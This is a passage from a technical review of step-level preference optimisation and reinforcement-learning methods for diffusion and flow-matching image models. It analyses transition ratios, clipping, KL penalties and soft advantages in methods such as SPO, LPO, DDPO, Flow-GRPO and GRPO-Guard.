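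### Scoring an unfinished image

Candidates from a shared state have no human labels, so these methods need a model to score them. SPO (step-by-step preference optimisation), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a preference model, while TailorPO uses an ordinary reward model. Both methods score the clean image that the network predicts from the noisy state. That prediction is an average over all the images the state could still become. If the state could lead to either of two sharp images, for example, the prediction is a blend of the two. The reward for the predicted image can therefore differ greatly from the average reward for the possible images.

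The prediction is so blurred at high noise that SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the process. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces LPO (latent preference optimisation), which scores the noisy state directly. Its reward model reuses the text encoder and denoising network of a diffusion model, which can already process inputs at any noise level. At each step, LPO draws four candidates from the same state and trains on the best and worst if their scores differ enough.

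The reward model is trained on pairs of finished images, with equal noise added to both and the original preference label kept. This assumes that the preference still holds after noising, an assumption LPO criticises in D3PO. It fails when, for example, the preferred image has finer detail but fits the prompt less well, since noise hides the detail first. To reduce such cases, the LPO paper keeps only the 168,539 of 511,840 pairs in which the preferred image matches the prompt at least as well as the other on two automatic measures and has an aesthetic score at most 0.5 lower. A stricter filter raised the aesthetic score of the final Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from 5.95 to 6.39 but made the model follow prompts less accurately.

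Wu and colleagues object to the scores in SPO and TailorPO for a different reason. The reward of the predicted image estimates the final outcome of all the steps so far, whereas one step's contribution is the change in that estimate. Their method, RDPO, ranks candidates by this change. But if RDPO measures the change from a previous state that both candidates share, it subtracts the same baseline from both rewards and their order stays the same. The order could change only if the candidates had different baselines, and the published formula is ambiguous about which states it compares.

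They nevertheless found a difference in a test without training. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew eight candidates and continued from the one with the highest score. The finished images had an average aesthetic score of 5.79 without selection, 5.93 when selecting with SPO's preference model, 6.02 with the reward of the predicted image and 6.24 with RDPO's score.

Wu and colleagues also observed that D3PO kept raising the probability of rejected samples relative to the reference model. RDPO subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever this happens:

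$$\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t,c)}\right)$$

The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would reward the increase. On animal prompts, adding the penalty to D3PO raised the aesthetic score from 6.46 to 7.33. TailorPO, which has shared states and step-level scores but no penalty, reached 6.66.

### SDPO: weighting the noised copies

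Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, keep forward noising and borrow importance sampling from reinforcement learning. For each noised training video they compute how probable a step is under the model relative to the forward process:

$$\log u_t=\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)-\log q(x_{t-1}\mid x_0,x_t)$$

Their simpler method, DPO-C&M, clips this weight to a range around 1 and multiplies the Diffusion-DPO loss by it. This only partly corrects for using noised copies instead of the model's own paths. A full correction would require a weight for the entire path, which includes the model's likelihood of the finished video. Clipping limits the correction further. Yang and colleagues describe the clipped weight as a soft mask, but with a range from 0.8 to 1.2, for example, even the least plausible step would keep 80% of its influence.

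The full method, SDPO, also addresses off-policy data, meaning samples that the current model did not generate. Its derivation multiplies each reward by $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)/p_{\text{data}}(x_0\mid c)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the training videos. A video therefore counts more if the current model would be likely to generate it. This exact weight is a ratio of endpoint probabilities, the same kind of quantity that Diffusion-DPO could not compute. In training, SDPO uses clipped weights for single steps instead.

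To show why off-policy data cause problems, Yang and colleagues trained with preferred videos from HunyuanVideo and rejected videos from CogVideoX-2B. The probabilities of both fell together, training became unstable, and the weights were lower than those for samples generated during training.

They also tracked the step probabilities of preferred and rejected videos during Diffusion-DPO training:

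| Timesteps | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0–100 | Probabilities fluctuate and often fall for both videos |
| 500–600 | Preferred videos are consistently more probable |
| 900–1000 | Probabilities rise for both but stay close together |

From this they conclude that the middle timesteps are the most informative. The weight $u_t$ rises with $t$ and levels off near 1 at about 500–600. They call timesteps 0–100 early but elsewhere describe early steps as nearly pure noise, so the direction of their time index is unclear. The rising weight fits the usual convention that small $t$ means little noise, because an error at low noise separates the two step distributions far more than an equal error at high noise.

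On VBench, an automatic benchmark for video, SDPO scored 81.53 and DPO-C&M 81.37, compared with 81.16 for Diffusion-DPO. These differences are small, but human raters ranked SDPO first on 67% of 200 prompts and DPO-C&M first on 29%.

LPO's results differ from Diffusion-DPO's on which timesteps matter. With LPO, training only on the noisiest steps, from 750 to 950, was almost as good as training on all of them. The two experiments use different models, losses and sources of labels. Diffusion-DPO attaches the label of the finished output to a heavily noised copy, while LPO scores each pair of noisy states separately. High-noise steps may therefore matter a great deal for quality but provide little signal when their labels are poor.

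### Better ratios or better training data

SPO and LPO use the same loss, transition ratios and 4,000 prompts, but differ in the reward model and the timesteps used for training. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. GenEval is the percentage of images that show the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt.

| Method | PickScore (×100) | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
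| None | 20.56 | 5.47 | 42.56 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 5.60 | 43.79 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 5.93 | 40.46 |
| LPO, timesteps 0–700 | 21.02 | 5.77 | 44.93 |
| LPO, timesteps 750–950 | 21.54 | 5.85 | 48.28 |
| LPO, all timesteps | 21.69 | 5.95 | 48.39 |

SPO and LPO compute the ratio in the same way, but SPO made the model worse at following prompts and LPO made it much better. When LPO was restricted to roughly the timesteps that SPO uses, its PickScore fell below SPO's. The choice of judge and timesteps can therefore affect results by more than the gap between SPO and Diffusion-DPO, which differ in the ratio, the judge and the source of the images.

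TailorPO scored higher than D3PO on five of the six reward measures that Wu and colleagues used with animal prompts, but the comparison has a similar problem because TailorPO changes both how states are paired and how they are scored. A test of shared states alone would keep the scoring model fixed and vary only whether the two candidates start from the same state.

The inversion methods hold more constant because they use the same images and human labels as Diffusion-DPO, but they change the noisy inputs on which the network trains. Inverted states resemble those a deterministic sampler visits, so training on them could improve the generated images even if the estimated ratio were no more accurate. Li et al. and Lu et al. judge their methods by image quality and do not check the estimates against computed log-likelihoods.

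## Ratios of single denoising steps in reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, as in D3PO, the training code stores every noisy state while the model generates an image. It therefore does not need to recover those states afterward, and the probability of each denoising step is a Gaussian density.

### Denoising as a sequence of actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, built denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) on this fact. The state is the prompt, the timestep and the noisy image $x_t$, and the action is the next image $x_{t-1}$. A reward function scores only the finished image, and all steps share that reward. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, independently arrived at the same formulation and added a KL penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) still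 describes PPO and GRPO for diffusion models in these terms.

The trained model and the old policy use the same fixed variance $s_t^2$ at each step, so the constants in the two Gaussian densities cancel. The log transition ratio is

$$\log\rho_t=\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{old}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2s_t^2}$$

The ratio of single denoising steps contains no ELBO, so it has no ELBO gap. It is also exact for any number of steps (DDPO used 50), because the sampler's own steps define the model that generates the images.

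The gradient of the average reward is exact as well. The log-probability of a path is a sum over its steps, and the starting noise does not depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r(c,x_0)]=\mathbb E\Big[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

where both averages run over the model's own paths. For the first update after sampling, nothing else is needed. Ratios come in when developers take several updates from one batch. DDPO takes four from every 256 images.

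The ratio is exact only if $\mu_\theta$ is the mean that the sampler actually used. Most text-to-image systems sample with guidance, which mixes a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. Black and colleagues therefore use the guided prediction in training too. In a related method that trains on reward-weighted images, training only the prompted prediction made the samples deteriorate after the first round. *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model's written reasoning and its image generation together, instead drops guidance during training. This saves a network evaluation at each step, and the model has to learn from the reward how to follow prompts.

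### From one step to the finished image

The product of all $T$ transition ratios is the exponentiated path ratio. Its average over the old policy's paths to the same image equals the exponentiated endpoint ratio. A training run samples only one path per image, so it estimates this average from a single value. Unlike a denoising-error estimate, this estimate is unbiased, but it can be far from the endpoint ratio.

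DDPO and DPOK do not use the product. They weight each step's gradient by that step's ratio alone:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(c,x_0)\Big]$$

This equals the true gradient only while the trained model and the old policy are identical, although both papers write it as a general equality. Once the two differ, an exact correction would multiply every term by the product of all the ratios. If all 50 ratios are 1.02, that product is 2.69, but each term gets a weight of only 1.02. Leaving out the other ratios makes the update steadier but adds some bias. PPO makes the same compromise with the tokens of a language model.

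Clipping limits the bias by keeping each ratio near one. PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 would be loose here, since 50 ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 9,100. DDPO and DPOK both clip each ratio to within 0.0001 of one, so 50 ratios at the upper limit multiply to about 1.005. Black and colleagues report needing a very small range compared with standard reinforcement learning tasks, but do not explain why.

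For their KL penalty, Fan and colleagues use the divergence between whole paths, the same upper bound on the divergence between finished images that Diffusion-DPO uses. It splits into one term per step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2s_t^2}\right]$$

They also simplify its gradient to save computation, ignoring how a change in an early step alters the states that later steps start from.

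In a test on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the KL penalty produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues trained without any KL penalty and still got higher scores than DPOK had reported on four prompts. On one of these prompts, "four wolves in the park", they optimised a different score, and the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

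### Making a flow model random

Flow-matching models normally generate images by solving an ODE, whose steps have no probability density. Flow-GRPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) and DanceGRPO (Xue and colleagues, 2025) replace the ODE with an SDE during training. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, describe both samplers. With time running from 1 (noise) to 0 (data), a step of length $h$ is

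$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\gamma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta\Big]+\gamma_t\sqrt h\;\epsilon,\qquad \hat\epsilon_\theta=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

The bracket contains the usual velocity and an extra portion of the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon_\theta$. The step replaces that extra portion with fresh noise. With an ideal network and small steps, this leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. The step is now a Gaussian with standard deviation $s_t=\gamma_t\sqrt h$, and its transition ratio has the same formula as in DDPO.

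Flow-GRPO sets $\gamma_t=\kappa\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which falls towards zero as the image becomes clean, while DanceGRPO uses a constant $\gamma_t=\kappa$. Both compute advantages from groups of images generated for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO adds a KL penalty towards the reference model, and DanceGRPO starts all images in a group from the same initial noise.

The transition ratios are computed for the SDE sampler. If users later generate images with the ODE, training has adjusted the probabilities of a sampler they do not use.

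A faster version of Flow-GRPO, which Liu, Ye and colleagues adopt, uses random steps only within a window of the denoising process and ODE steps elsewhere. It computes ratios and gradients only for the random steps. The ODE steps also change with every update because they come from the same network, but the method treats them as fixed, so even its first gradient is no longer the exact gradient of the reward.

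### The distribution of an exact ratio

The distribution of a transition ratio follows from a short calculation. Consider one coordinate of the image. The old policy draws $x=\mu_{\text{old}}+s z$, where $z$ is standard normal, and the update has moved the mean by $u$ standard deviations, so $\mu_\theta=\mu_{\text{old}}+su$. The log-ratio is

$$\tfrac12 z^2-\tfrac12(z-u)^2=uz-\tfrac12u^2$$

Over $n$ coordinates with independent noise, these terms add up to a normal variable:

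$$\log\rho\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2},\;\lambda\right),\qquad \lambda=\sum_{m=1}^{n}u_m^2=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2}{s^2}$$

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) call $\lambda$ the path variance in *λ-Controlled GRPO*. It measures how far the update has moved the step, in units of the sampler's noise. The law holds for a given starting state $x_t$ and requires both models to use the same noise.

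The exponential of a normal variable with mean $m$ and variance $v$ has mean $e^{m+v/2}$ and median $e^m$. The transition ratio therefore has mean exactly 1, median $e^{-\lambda/2}$ and variance $e^\lambda-1$:

| $\lambda$ | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Share of ratios below 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 52% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 69% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0067 | 94% | 22,000 |
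| 89 | 1 | $5\times10^{-20}$ | 99.9999% | $4\times10^{38}$ |

When $\lambda$ is large, almost all ratios are tiny, and a few enormous ones keep the mean at 1. A batch of ordinary size would contain none of these, so its average would be far below 1 even though the formula is exact.

$\lambda$ easily becomes large because an image has many coordinates. If an update moves each of the 16,384 numbers in a compressed image by 1% of the noise's standard deviation, $\lambda$ is already 1.6.

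### When the sampling noise goes to zero

The noise variance is in the denominator of $\lambda$. If the two means differ by a total distance of 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.01 at a noise level of $s=0.1$ and 100 at $s=0.001$. As $s$ goes to zero, the two Gaussians shrink to separate points, and an image that one model generates becomes impossible under the other. The log-ratio then goes to minus infinity, no matter how similar the two models' images are.

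The one-dimensional example shows how much of this comes from the sampler alone. Let one model be the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the other the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(1,1)$. The divergence between their outputs is 0.5 for any amount of sampling noise. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and many small steps, a calculation gives the divergence between their paths:

| Noise setting $\kappa$ | KL between outputs | KL between paths |
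|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 25.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | Infinite |

At $\kappa=\sqrt2$ the sampler adds noise at the same rate as the forward process. All paths to a given output then have the same path ratio, which equals the endpoint ratio. As the noise decreases, the path ratio depends more on which path the sampler took. At $\kappa=0.1$ the log path ratio has a variance of about 50, compared with 1 for the log endpoint ratio.

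The same effect operates within a single run. Substituting Flow-GRPO's schedule gives

$$\lambda_t=h\,\frac{(1+\kappa^2/2)^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

so an equal change in velocity produces a $\lambda$ that is 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. Wang, Priye and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ diverges near the clean end unless the change in velocity shrinks there as well. DanceGRPO's constant noise is gentler. At $\kappa=0.3$, for instance, the factor between those two times is about 2.

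An exact KL penalty is just as uneven across noise levels, because each step's divergence is $\lambda/2$, with $\lambda$ computed using the reference model instead of the old policy. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that the weak penalty at high noise allowed reward hacking. They instead penalise the unweighted squared difference in velocity. This treats all noise levels alike, but it is no longer DPOK's upper bound on the divergence between images.

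### What averaging over the image does

According to Wang, Priye and colleagues, practical Flow-GRPO code takes the mean of the log-probabilities of the $n$ coordinates, although the formula requires their sum. The stored quantity is therefore $\log\rho/n$, and exponentiating it gives the $n$-th root of the transition ratio.

Let $\bar\lambda=\lambda/n$ be the average squared shift per coordinate. The averaged log-ratio then has

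$$\text{mean}=-\frac{\bar\lambda}{2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\bar\lambda}{n}$$

An exact log-ratio with the same mean would have variance $\bar\lambda$. The averaged log-ratio has the same shift, but its variance is $\bar\lambda/n$.

Wang, Priye and colleagues checked this law in a very small version of Stable Diffusion 3, with eight denoising steps and a reward for images that compress well. These are the values at the final step, averaged over three runs:

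| Averaged log-ratio | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $-0.0027$ | $-0.0027$ |
| Variance | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ | $7.3\times10^{-7}$ |

The predicted mean, which uses a measured $\bar\lambda$ of 0.0054, is right to two digits. The measured variance is about twice the prediction. Part of this difference is expected, because a batch mixes many starting states with different values of $\bar\lambda$. A spread of about 23% around the average $\bar\lambda$ would explain the whole difference.

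The measured median ratio was 0.9973. The standard deviation was 0.00086, so a ratio of 1 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the averaged log-ratios are roughly normal, fewer than one ratio in a thousand exceeds 1.

Wang, Liang and colleagues report that the average ratio in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO is below 1, although the exact transition ratio averages 1. Taking a root of the exact ratio explains the difference. It doesn't change which ratios are below 1, but it shrinks the rare large ratios that would otherwise bring the mean up to 1. The resulting mean is $\exp(-\bar\lambda/2+\bar\lambda/2n)$, or 0.9973 in the small model.

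*GRPO-Guard* explains the shift differently. It shows that the log-ratio has a negative mean and concludes that the ratios themselves average less than 1, an inference that fails for the exact ratio. It also presents the shift as a difference between Gaussian steps and language-model tokens. But the average log-ratio under the old policy is minus a KL divergence for any pair of distributions, so it is negative for tokens too.

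The numbers in *GRPO-Guard* do fit averaging. *GRPO-Guard* reports that ratios typically lie within 0.001 of 1. An exact ratio that varied so little would have $\lambda$ near $10^{-6}$, and its log would have a mean of about $-5 \times 10^{-7}$, a shift too small to see in a plot.

Averaging may also explain why the clip range is so small. If the ratio were exact, moving each of 16,384 coordinates by a millionth of the noise's standard deviation would typically move the ratio more than 0.0001 away from 1, which is outside the clip range. If the ratio is averaged, the same clip range allows an exact log-ratio between about $-1.6$ and $+1.6$. Neither DDPO's paper nor DPOK's mentions averaging, so this explanation is a conjecture for those two methods.

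The exact ratio would have been useless in the small model because practically every sample would have fallen outside a clipping band around 1. The two predicted values imply about 16,400 coordinates, and multiplying this number by $\bar\lambda$ gives $\lambda\approx89$, which corresponds to the last row of the table of exact ratios. The averaged ratio stays near 1 and lets training proceed, but it is not an importance weight and no longer corrects for the difference between the trained model and the old policy.

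### GRPO-Guard

Wang, Liang and colleagues used a clip range of 0.0001 for their Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO baselines. Even a small shift of $-0.0027$ is 27 times as large, enough to put almost every ratio below the lower clipping limit.

PPO's clipping then removes the gradient of samples with a negative advantage but hardly ever of those with a positive one, because their ratios would have to rise above the clipping range. In the Flow-GRPO runs that Wang, Liang and colleagues examined, no ratio exceeded the upper limit. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last of the eight steps, where the noise is smallest and the ratios vary most. Clipping rarely acted at high noise.

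They argue that this missing constraint leads to over-optimisation. The proxy reward (the score used in training) kept rising while other measures of quality collapsed. Models trained to render text filled more and more of the image with lettering and lost the rest of the scene. Models trained on PickScore produced nearly the same face for every random seed.

Their correction, RatioNorm, adds back the expected shift and multiplies by the step's standard deviation:

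$$\log\hat\rho_t=s_t\left(\log\rho_t+\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2}{2s_t^2}\right)=\big\langle\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}},\;\epsilon\big\rangle$$

The result has mean zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on the sampler's noise. A further factor of $1/h$ in the loss (adjusted for DanceGRPO's constant noise) reduces the variation in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold.

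RatioNorm also changes the gradient. The original log-ratio is highest when the new mean reaches the sampled point $x_{t-h}$, so its gradient weakens as the mean approaches that point. The corrected log-ratio is linear in the mean, so its gradient stays constant even past that point, and clipping has to stop an update that would previously have slowed without it.

Wang, Liang and colleagues evaluated images with three quality models that were not used in training. They divided each score by the original model's score and averaged the three ratios, so 1.00 means unchanged quality. SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev are flow-matching image models.

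| Model and training reward | Method | Training reward reached | Other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| | with GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| | with GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| | with GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 0.88 |
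| | with GRPO-Guard | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | DanceGRPO | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| | with GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 1.02 |

At nearly the same training reward, GRPO-Guard's other scores were better in all five comparisons. Human raters also preferred its images for overall quality on GenEval and text rendering. On SD3.5-M with GenEval, though, quality still fell well below that of the original model.

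An ablation on text rendering supports the diagnosis. Correcting the mean alone considerably slowed the decline in quality. Equalising the spread as well slowed it further but slightly limited the training reward.

However, the compared runs differed in learning rate as well as in the ratio. The baselines used $3\times10^{-4}$, while GRPO-Guard used $10^{-4}$ on SD3.5-M and $2\times10^{-4}$ on FLUX.1-dev, and smaller updates may reduce over-optimisation by themselves. All runs also omitted the original Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, so the results do not show how much RatioNorm adds when the penalty is used.

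### λ-Controlled GRPO

RatioNorm leaves a spread that still depends on how far each mean has moved. Wang, Priye and colleagues use the predicted law to remove this dependence too. Write $\bar\xi=\log\rho/n$ for the averaged log-ratio and $\delta$ for the clip range. They standardise $\bar\xi$ with its predicted mean and variance and build a new ratio from the result:

$$z=\frac{\bar\xi+\bar\lambda/2}{\sqrt{\bar\lambda/n}},\qquad \tilde\rho=\exp\!\big(\delta z-\tfrac12\delta^2\big)$$

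In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. If $z$ is standard normal, $\tilde\rho$ has mean 1 and its log has standard deviation $\delta$, so ordinary clip ranges such as 0.2 become usable again. The code treats $\bar\lambda$ as a constant when it computes gradients, so the pull towards the sampled point, which RatioNorm removes, remains.

The calibrated ratio doesn't measure how far the model has moved. With $\delta=0.2$, about 31% of the values of $\tilde\rho$ fall outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2 whether the update was tiny or large. A separate budget has to limit the size of the update. It reduces the weight of a step in the loss when that step's average $\bar\lambda$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

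$$w_t=\min\!\left(1,\sqrt{\tau/\bar\lambda_t}\right),\qquad \tau=\frac{-\log q}{\text{number of late steps}}$$

$q$ is meant to be the share of samples that remain effective after importance weighting. With $q=0.95$ and five late steps, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.0103. This reading assumes that the log-weights have variance $\bar\lambda$, but the exact log-ratio has variance $n\bar\lambda$ and the averaged log-ratio has variance $\bar\lambda/n$. In the small model, the averaged weights kept 99.9996% of the samples effective without any correction. The threshold is better understood as a limit on how far each step may move.

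For the main tests, Wang, Priye and colleagues trained SD3.5 Medium on a single GPU, used 256 prompts to choose the best saved model and evaluated it on 762 others. A second set of experiments used FLUX.1-dev and added Flow-GRPO without any correction. GenEval used a separate set of 2,148 images.

| Held-out test | Flow-GRPO | RatioNorm | λ-Controlled GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, text-rendering reward | – | 0.563 | 0.583 |
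| SD3.5, text exactly right | – | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| SD3.5, PickScore | – | 0.828 | 0.836 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.843 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text-rendering reward | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.661 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.654 |

The clearest gain is in PickScore on SD3.5, where λ-Controlled GRPO won on 61% of prompts and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0059 to 0.0092. On FLUX.1-dev, it did no better than uncorrected Flow-GRPO on PickScore, and the differences in text rendering and GenEval are within statistical error. Each FLUX result comes from one random seed. The SD3.5 comparisons show an improvement over RatioNorm, but without an uncorrected baseline they don't show how much either correction helps.

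The budget cannot explain the text-rendering result on SD3.5. The average $\bar\lambda$ over the late steps was 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the threshold, so those steps kept their full weight. In the PickScore run, which had a lower threshold of 0.002, $\bar\lambda$ stayed close to the threshold and the score improved throughout training. With RatioNorm, $\bar\lambda$ rose to 3.4 times that threshold by step 80, while PickScore on the selection prompts fell from 0.8325 at step 40 to 0.8126.

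## Advantages as estimates of the log-ratio

Denoising errors and transition ratios measure how far training has already moved the model. The KL-penalised objective has a known solution in which the rewards determine every log-ratio, and therefore how far the model should move. Some methods compute these log-ratios and train the model towards them. Others use rewards only to weight ordinary denoising training, so they don't need the ratio.

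### The soft advantage

Take the KL-penalised objective for whole denoising paths, with a reward for the finished image only. Uehara and colleagues solve it one step at a time, working backwards from the image. The central quantity is the soft value of a noisy state:

$$v_t(x_t)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[\exp(r(c,x_0)/\beta)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

The average runs over all the images that the reference model could still reach from $x_t$. A finished image has only itself to reach, so $v_0=r$. Every route from $x_t$ to an image passes through some $x_{t-1}$, which links neighbouring values:

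$$\exp\!\big(v_t(x_t)/\beta\big)=\mathbb E_{x_{t-1}\sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t,c)}\Big[\exp\!\big(v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

The best distribution for a single step is the reference model's distribution multiplied by $\exp(v_{t-1}/\beta)$ and divided by a normaliser. By the recursion, that normaliser is $\exp(v_t/\beta)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}=v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-v_t(x_t)$$

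The right-hand side is the soft advantage, the change in soft value over one step. Over a whole path the intermediate values cancel:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}=r(c,x_0)-v_T(x_T)$$

In the D3PO example above, the reference model reaches rewards of 5 or 6 with equal probability from state A, and rewards of 1 or 2 with equal probability from state B. If it also chooses between A and B with equal probability, and $\beta=1$, the soft values are 5.62 for A, 1.62 for B and 4.95 for the starting state.

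| Path | Reward | Soft advantage, first step | Soft advantage, second step | Sum | Reward minus mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better step | 6 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| A, worse step | 5 | 0.68 | $-0.62$ | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| B, better step | 2 | $-3.33$ | 0.38 | $-2.95$ | $-1.5$ |
| B, worse step | 1 | $-3.33$ | $-0.62$ | $-3.95$ | $-2.5$ |

The identity holds only at the optimum. Before the first update, the trained model equals the reference model and all its log-ratios are zero, while the soft advantages in the table are not. A soft advantage is therefore a target for the log-ratio and doesn't measure the model's current log-ratio. The identity also needs the soft value as its baseline. The last column subtracts the mean reward, 3.5, instead, so each entry overestimates the log path ratio by 1.45.

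If the starting noise $x_T$ carries no information about which image will result, $v_T$ is the constant $\beta\log Z(c)$ and the sum reduces to the identity behind DPO. Otherwise the optimal model should also prefer promising starting noises, so Uehara and colleagues optimise the choice of $x_T$ as well. With this step included, they prove that the optimal model and the reference model have the same distribution of $x_t$ given $x_{t-1}$, and therefore the same distribution over paths to a given image. This is exactly the condition under which the average path ratio in Diffusion-DPO's derivation equals the endpoint ratio.

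Image models normally keep the Gaussian starting noise fixed. The less randomness the sampler adds, the more the starting noise determines the image and the less the later steps can change. For an ODE sampler, which adds none, $v_T(x_T)$ is the reward of the final image, and every soft advantage is zero.

### The reward of the predicted image

Computing $v_t$ exactly would mean finishing the image many times from every noisy state. A much cheaper substitute is the score of the predicted clean image, which SPO and TailorPO use to rank candidates:

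$$v_t(x_t)\approx r\big(c,\hat x_0(x_t)\big),\qquad \hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\alpha_t}$$

The second formula is Tweedie's, which turns an ideal noise prediction into the average of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) both rely on this approximation.

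This approximation replaces the log-average of exponentiated rewards with the average reward, which is lower unless all the rewards are equal. It then replaces the average reward with the reward of the average image, which can be higher or lower. Both errors vanish near the end of sampling, when only one image remains possible, and both can be large at high noise.

A calculation in one dimension gives an idea of the size. Let the reference model generate $\mathcal N(0,1)$, let the reward be $-\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and let $\beta=1$. The exact soft value is

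$$v_t=-\frac{(\hat x_0-1)^2}{2(1+\sigma_t^2)}-\tfrac12\log(1+\sigma_t^2)$$

and the approximation is $-\tfrac12(\hat x_0-1)^2$. The approximation exaggerates the difference between any two states at the same noise level by the factor $1+\sigma_t^2$, which is 1.1 when $\sigma_t^2=0.1$ and 1.9 when $\sigma_t^2=0.9$. It treats a poor prediction as final, although later steps could still correct it.

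Some of this error cancels over a whole path. If a method uses the change in the predicted image's reward as the soft advantage, as RDPO's score does, the advantages sum to the final reward minus the reward of the first prediction. Errors in the intermediate rewards only shift credit from one step to another.

SPO skips the noisiest steps because the predictions there are too blurred to score. Kang and colleagues instead replace Tweedie's formula with a consistency model, a network trained to jump from a noisy state straight to the clean image at the end of its ODE trajectory. Their method, soft Q-based diffusion finetuning (SQDF), minimises

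$$\mathbb E\Big[-\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r\big(c,f_\psi(x_{t-1})\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\psi$ is the consistency model and $\gamma\le1$ is a discount factor. The gradient of the reward flows through $x_{t-1}$ into the network, and the KL term between two Gaussians has a closed form, so SQDF never evaluates a sampled log-ratio.

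A consistency model gives the reward function one plausible image to score, although an SDE sampler could still reach many others. In the one-dimensional example, the ODE leaves every point where it is, so the consistency model returns $x_t$ itself. At $\sigma_t^2=0.5$, the exact soft values of $x_t=1.41$ and $x_t=-1.41$ differ by 1.33. The estimated difference is 2.00 with Tweedie's formula and 2.83 with the consistency model. The example leaves out the main reason for using a consistency model, which is that the reward model has trouble with blurred images.

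The discount factor gives less weight to the noisy early steps. Both papers argue that these steps have little influence on the final image because the later steps add so much randomness. With 50 steps and $\gamma=0.95$, the first step's reward term would count at 8% of its full size. Discounting limits the damage from the least reliable predictions, but it changes the optimum because an exact soft advantage already reflects how much a step matters. In the table above, the first step affects the reward far more than the second does, determining whether it is near 5.5 or near 1.5. LPO also did almost as well when it trained only on very noisy steps.

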